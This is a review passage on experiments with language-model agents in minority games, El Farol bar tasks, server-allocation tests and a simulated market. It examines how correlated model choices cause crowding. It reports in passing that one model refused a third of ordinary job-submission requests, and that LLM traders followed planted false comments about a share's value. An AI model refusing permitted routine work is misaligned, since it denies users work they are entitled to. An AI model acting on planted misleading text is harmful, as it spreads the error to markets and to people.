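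Fixed roles are not the only way to coordinate. The review describes an experiment by Rao, Han and Xu in which agents adjusted their probabilities of acting directly, without estimating values. Each agent remained almost random, yet volatility was low because the agents' choices were weakly anticorrelated. A very weak correlation is enough. If every agent chooses each side half the time and every pair of agents has correlation ρ, then

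volatility = 1 + (N - 1)ρ.

If 101 agents choose independently, volatility is 1. A pairwise correlation of -0.008 between their choices lowers it to 0.2, although any two agents would still look independent to an observer. A correlation of +0.01 raises it to 2.

### Mixing two kinds of learner

*Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combined Q-learners with the fixed-table agents of the 1997 game. All 301 agents saw only the last three winning sides. Q-learners alone produced lower volatility than coin-tossers. Adding fixed-table agents lowered it further until they made up about 73% of the agents, after which volatility jumped.

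The crowd formula for the 1997 game gives a volatility of about 12.5 for 301 fixed-table agents with such a short memory playing on their own. The Q-learners formed the anticrowd that these agents lacked. Two groups of Q-learners chose opposite sides and rarely changed, while a third moved against the fixed-table agents. This third group grew as the number of fixed-table agents increased, until too few Q-learners were left to offset the fixed-table agents' swings.

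Agents in the third group chose whichever side had won several rounds in a row. This helped everyone by filling the side that others neglected, but these agents earned less than the other Q-learners. Zhang and colleagues identify this behaviour with the momentum strategy of buying when prices rise and selling when they fall, but under the usual price rule it is the opposite. Buyers win the minority game when sellers outnumber them, which is when the price falls, so an agent that buys after a run of wins for buyers is buying after a run of falling prices.

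### Small language models with gene values

Johnson gave seven language-model agents the gene value from the 1999 game and had them compete for a resource with a capacity C between 1 and 6. The models were GPT-2 (used twice), GPT-2 Medium, two versions of Pythia and two of OPT. They have between 124 million and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by 2026 standards. Johnson chose them because small devices could run them without an internet connection.

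Each model receives the recent numbers of requests as text, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each digit that might come next. The program running the game adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, s, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. An agent with gene value p then requests the resource with probability

ps + (1 - p)(1 - s).

If s is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 makes a request 80% of the time and an agent with p = 0 makes one 20% of the time. An agent with p = ½ makes one half the time, whatever the forecast. The language models only supply the forecast, which came from a shared table in the 1999 game. They do not receive the capacity as input, choose an action, or learn during the game.

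Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Language models | Gene value | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | Fixed at 1 | No |
| 2 | Identical | Adapts | No |
| 3 | Different | Fixed at 1 | No |
| 4 | Different | Adapts | No |
| 5 | Different | Adapts | Yes |

When the resource was scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With room for four or more of the seven agents, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads when capacity was high. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

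Level 1 has a hidden advantage over the higher levels because its average demand exactly matches capacity. Johnson treats it as a baseline in which each agent independently makes a request with probability C/N. By the binomial formula, seven such agents overload the resource in 26% of rounds when C = 1 and in 32% when C = 2. Nothing keeps average demand at capacity in the higher levels, so comparing them with Level 1 shows the benefit of knowing the capacity as well as the harm from sophistication.

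At level 5, agents join others with similar gene values and leave a group when their loyalty to it falls too low. They typically formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Johnson uses the idea behind crowds and anticrowds to explain the results by the sizes of these groups. Agents that act together contribute the square of their number to the variance of demand, so a group of seven contributes 49, while groups of three, three and one contribute 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Limiting group size reduces overloads when the resource is scarce. When it is plentiful, groups of three are too small to use all of it, and their fluctuations are larger than they need to be. With 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when C = 6 and increased them by 8.9 points when C = 10.

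The figure of 19 comes from treating the two groups of three as unrelated. Seven independent agents would contribute only 7. If the groups always did the opposite of each other, they would cancel out, and demand would be three or four in every round, always exceeding a capacity of two but never a capacity of four. This explains the crossover more directly than the variance does.

At C = 1, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of their rounds. They won mostly by holding back when their models forecast an overload, so they collected points without getting the resource, like the agents who stay at home in a frozen crowd. Johnson nevertheless presents the result as some individuals profiting while the system fails.

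### Larger models in groups of three and four

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) let language models make the choice themselves. Each agent was given the number of players, the capacity and the recent attendance, and told to win as often as possible. Most were also given a personality, such as "optimist" or "contrarian". The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

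In groups of four with room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. The right benchmark for this case is 31.25%, the chance that at least three of four coin-tossers make a request. Mori and Johnson also give a benchmark of 25.9%, but this applies to three agents with room for one, each of which makes a request with probability ⅓:

1 - (⅔)<sup>3</sup> - 3 × ⅓ × (⅔)<sup>2</sup> = 7/27.

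The second benchmark suits an engineer who wants to avoid overloads better than a player who wants to win. When three agents share a resource with room for one, they are playing the ordinary minority game. The expected number of winners is highest when every agent tosses a fair coin, but this overloads the resource half the time.

Mori and Johnson warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. Their 43 runs, each lasting 30 to 100 rounds, also varied the group size, the capacity, the personalities and the way they added randomness. They report no confidence intervals for the two overload rates. Personality clearly affected how often overloads occurred. With three large models and a capacity of one, overloads ranged from 25% of rounds when all the agents were risk-averse to 89% when all were optimists.

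Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads largely to similar reasoning, which makes agents act at the same time. But the larger models must also have made requests too often, because if at least three agents make requests in 72.5% of rounds, average demand is at least about 2.2, above the capacity of two. If they made requests about 74% of the time, even independent choices would have produced this overload rate. The action sequences in the groups that shared a personality were nearly uncorrelated, although Mori and Johnson caution that this measure is not very informative when agents almost always do the same thing.

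The "tribes" in Mori and Johnson's title are clusters of agents that behaved similarly, not groups that acted together. Mori and Johnson pooled 154 agents from all the runs and sorted them into three clusters, which they call aggressive, conservative and opportunistic. Most members of a cluster never met. The clusters are also hard to reconcile with the main result. Of the 20 large-model agents in groups of four, 19 were in the aggressive cluster. On average, a member of that cluster made a request during an overload in only 21% of all rounds. But overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, with at least three of the four agents making requests each time, so the average for those 20 agents would have to be at least 54%, and the two averages cannot both describe the same runs.

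Johnson later cited this experiment as confirmation that more capable models do worse, without mentioning the confounds. The experiment shows that these models, with these prompts, often requested too much, but it is weak evidence that capability was the cause.

Language models also respond to the story around the game. In Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, 20 GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and could talk to others nearby. They had no assigned goal, and those inside the bar learned only whether it was comfortable. In ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the crowding threshold of 12. Many agents gathered before going in, and those who had been inside longer were more likely to stay when it became crowded. Takata and colleagues compare this to people settling for a good enough evening.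 Since the agents scored no points, the experiment does not show how well they could have avoided the crowd if they had tried.

### When a stronger model loses its edge

The 11 copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite that performed as well as coin-tossers were part of an experiment on the benefit of using a stronger model. Chong and colleagues replaced some of the copies with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each round, every agent saw the last three winning sides and its own record, wrote a short rationale and chose a side. The agents were not told which models the others used.

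Suppose that after some history the weaker agents lean to the left, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. A stronger agent detects this and goes right with probability q. If left counts as +1 and right as -1, a weaker agent contributes 2ε on average and a stronger one -(2q - 1). When a share f of the agents are strong, the average imbalance per agent is

2ε(1 - f) - (2q - 1)f.

As long as this is positive, the left is crowded and the stronger agents tend to win. It reaches zero at

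f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q - 1).

Chong and colleagues estimated ε as 0.039 from runs with only weak agents, and q as 0.737 from runs with one strong agent. This gives f* = 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. The estimate of f* is rough, with a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25.

Beyond that share, the result depends on how the strong agents treat one another. If each keeps opposing the weak agents' lean, together they make the right side crowded and lose. If they could divide themselves between the sides, they would keep an edge. Chong and colleagues calculated both cases for 11 agents. They also calculated a control in which the strong agents share a rule that ignores the weak agents' lean, opposing it after only half of the histories. The figures are the strong agents' average points per round minus the weak agents':

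| Strong agents | Measured | All oppose the lean | Divide themselves | Shared rule ignores the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | -0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | -0.05 |
| 3 | -0.04 | -0.06 | +0.21 | -0.11 |
| 6 | -0.33 | -0.30 | +0.36 | -0.28 |

The measurements clearly rule out a successful division of roles. They are weaker evidence on whether the stronger model had worked out what the weaker one would do. Six agents out of 11 are a majority, so they lose if they all choose the same side, whatever their reason. The best evidence of insight would be that a single strong agent lost only 0.13 points per round, compared with about 0.25 for the others, but the standard error of that difference is 0.13, larger than the difference itself. Across the experiment, strong agents chose the opposite side from the one the weak agents leaned toward in 54% of cases.

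When all 11 agents used the stronger model, they lost 0.40 points each per round, compared with 0.26 for 11 copies of the weaker one. Their choices had an average correlation of 0.16, which by the formula above gives a volatility of 2.6, close to the measured 2.59. The weaker model's copies had a correlation of zero. The stronger model was therefore more consistent, and this consistency increases losses when many players use the same model. Chong and colleagues suggest testing a mid-range model with the same share of players to help separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of sharing it.

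They also tried to make the agents' choices less alike by giving each agent a private random number to use or ignore. With two and six strong agents, the correlation between the strong agents fell from about 0.25 to 0.01 and 0.09, but with three it barely changed. The stronger model did not regain its advantage in groups, and the single strong agent lost its advantage too. Few choices seem to have depended on the number. Using it to toss a coin at a fixed rate would also have weakened the strong agents when they were rare, because the theory requires a rate that rises with their share. With six strong agents, each would have to toss a coin in at least 86% of rounds, leaving few rounds in which a stronger model could help.

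All these figures come from one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs of 100 rounds for each setting. But other experiments also find that copies of a model often fail to make different choices. Chong and colleagues cite a study by Ballestero and colleagues that paired each of 16 language models with a copy of itself. When the game rewarded different choices, the copies made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

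### The same evidence or different numbers

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent jobs to two servers. In the main test, nine agents each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. An outdated report listed A as out of service, but all the agents saw a record showing that A had just processed a job.

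GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A. About six jobs were finished and B stood idle, although eight could have been finished. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 0.74, the average would have been 7.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made a different mistake, sending most of its requests to the smaller server and finishing 4.9 jobs. (By December 2026 there were stronger models than these, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which none of the experiments in this section used.)

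Private numbers worked much better here than in the experiment with Gemini 3.1. They raised the average to about 7.4 jobs for both Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, even though neither model was told how to use them. Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. Haiku and Luna kept choosing A almost every time, and Opus refused a third of the requests.

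The numbers had to differ within a group. When Ezaki and colleagues gave all nine Sol agents the same number, the group finished 5.1 jobs, compared with 7.3 when the numbers differed. Across all groups, Sol chose A almost equally often in both cases.

This is the opposite of Cavagna's result for the 1997 game, in which agents with different tables could coordinate only if they all received the same signal. Copies of a language model have, in effect, the same table, so they make the same choice when they receive the same signal. Giving them separate signals at least makes their choices independent.

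More public information can make crowding worse. In another test, with both servers working throughout, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose A, the ten whose requests failed then chose B, and the eight still waiting returned to A. When Ezaki and colleagues hid these counts, the agents finished their jobs sooner.

### A market in which agreement helps

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which agents do not need to differ from one another. A share is worth 100 at first, then 120, then 90. Every language-model trader receives a noisy signal of the share's current value, and the other traders place random orders. Ross and colleagues measured the average distance between the price and the true value.

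This distance shrank steadily as language models replaced random traders. When all the traders were language models, it was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking had little to do with general ability. Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, and Sonnet, the most capable of the three, placed the smallest.

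Agreement helps here because the right action does not depend on what the others do. If the price is 100 and the share is worth 120, every trader should buy until the gap closes. In a minority game with 11 agents, buying is right only if no more than four others buy. Agreement is also safer in this market because the price rule divides net orders by the number of traders, so a thousand traders who each buy one share move the price no further than ten would. Ross and colleagues judged the price rather than the traders' profits, and traders who agree about the value still compete to buy before the price rises.

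The benefit disappeared when the traders shared a false belief. In another version, all of them read eight comments per round claiming that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error then grew with the share of language models and reached five to seven times the error in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's moved the price towards the true value, whereas all of the three models' orders did so when the comments were neutral.

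Ross and colleagues express the danger as a limit on diversification. If each trader's action has an unexplained part with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and these parts have an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 - ρ)σ<sup>2</sup>/N + ρσ<sup>2</sup>.

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Apart from the scale, the formula is the same as the one for volatility in the minority game. The responses of seven language models to 64 market scenarios gave an estimate of 0.010 for the second term, about half the variance of a single model. Using models from different companies did not clearly help, and pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated.

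That last finding is less certain than their statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. The "unexplained" part is what remains after allowing only for the gap between price and value, but the scenarios also varied recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. Capable models may agree partly because they all respond sensibly to the same information.

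The false comments told the agents to trade on a lower estimate. The agents that obeyed were again pushing the price towards a value they agreed on, but this time it was wrong.
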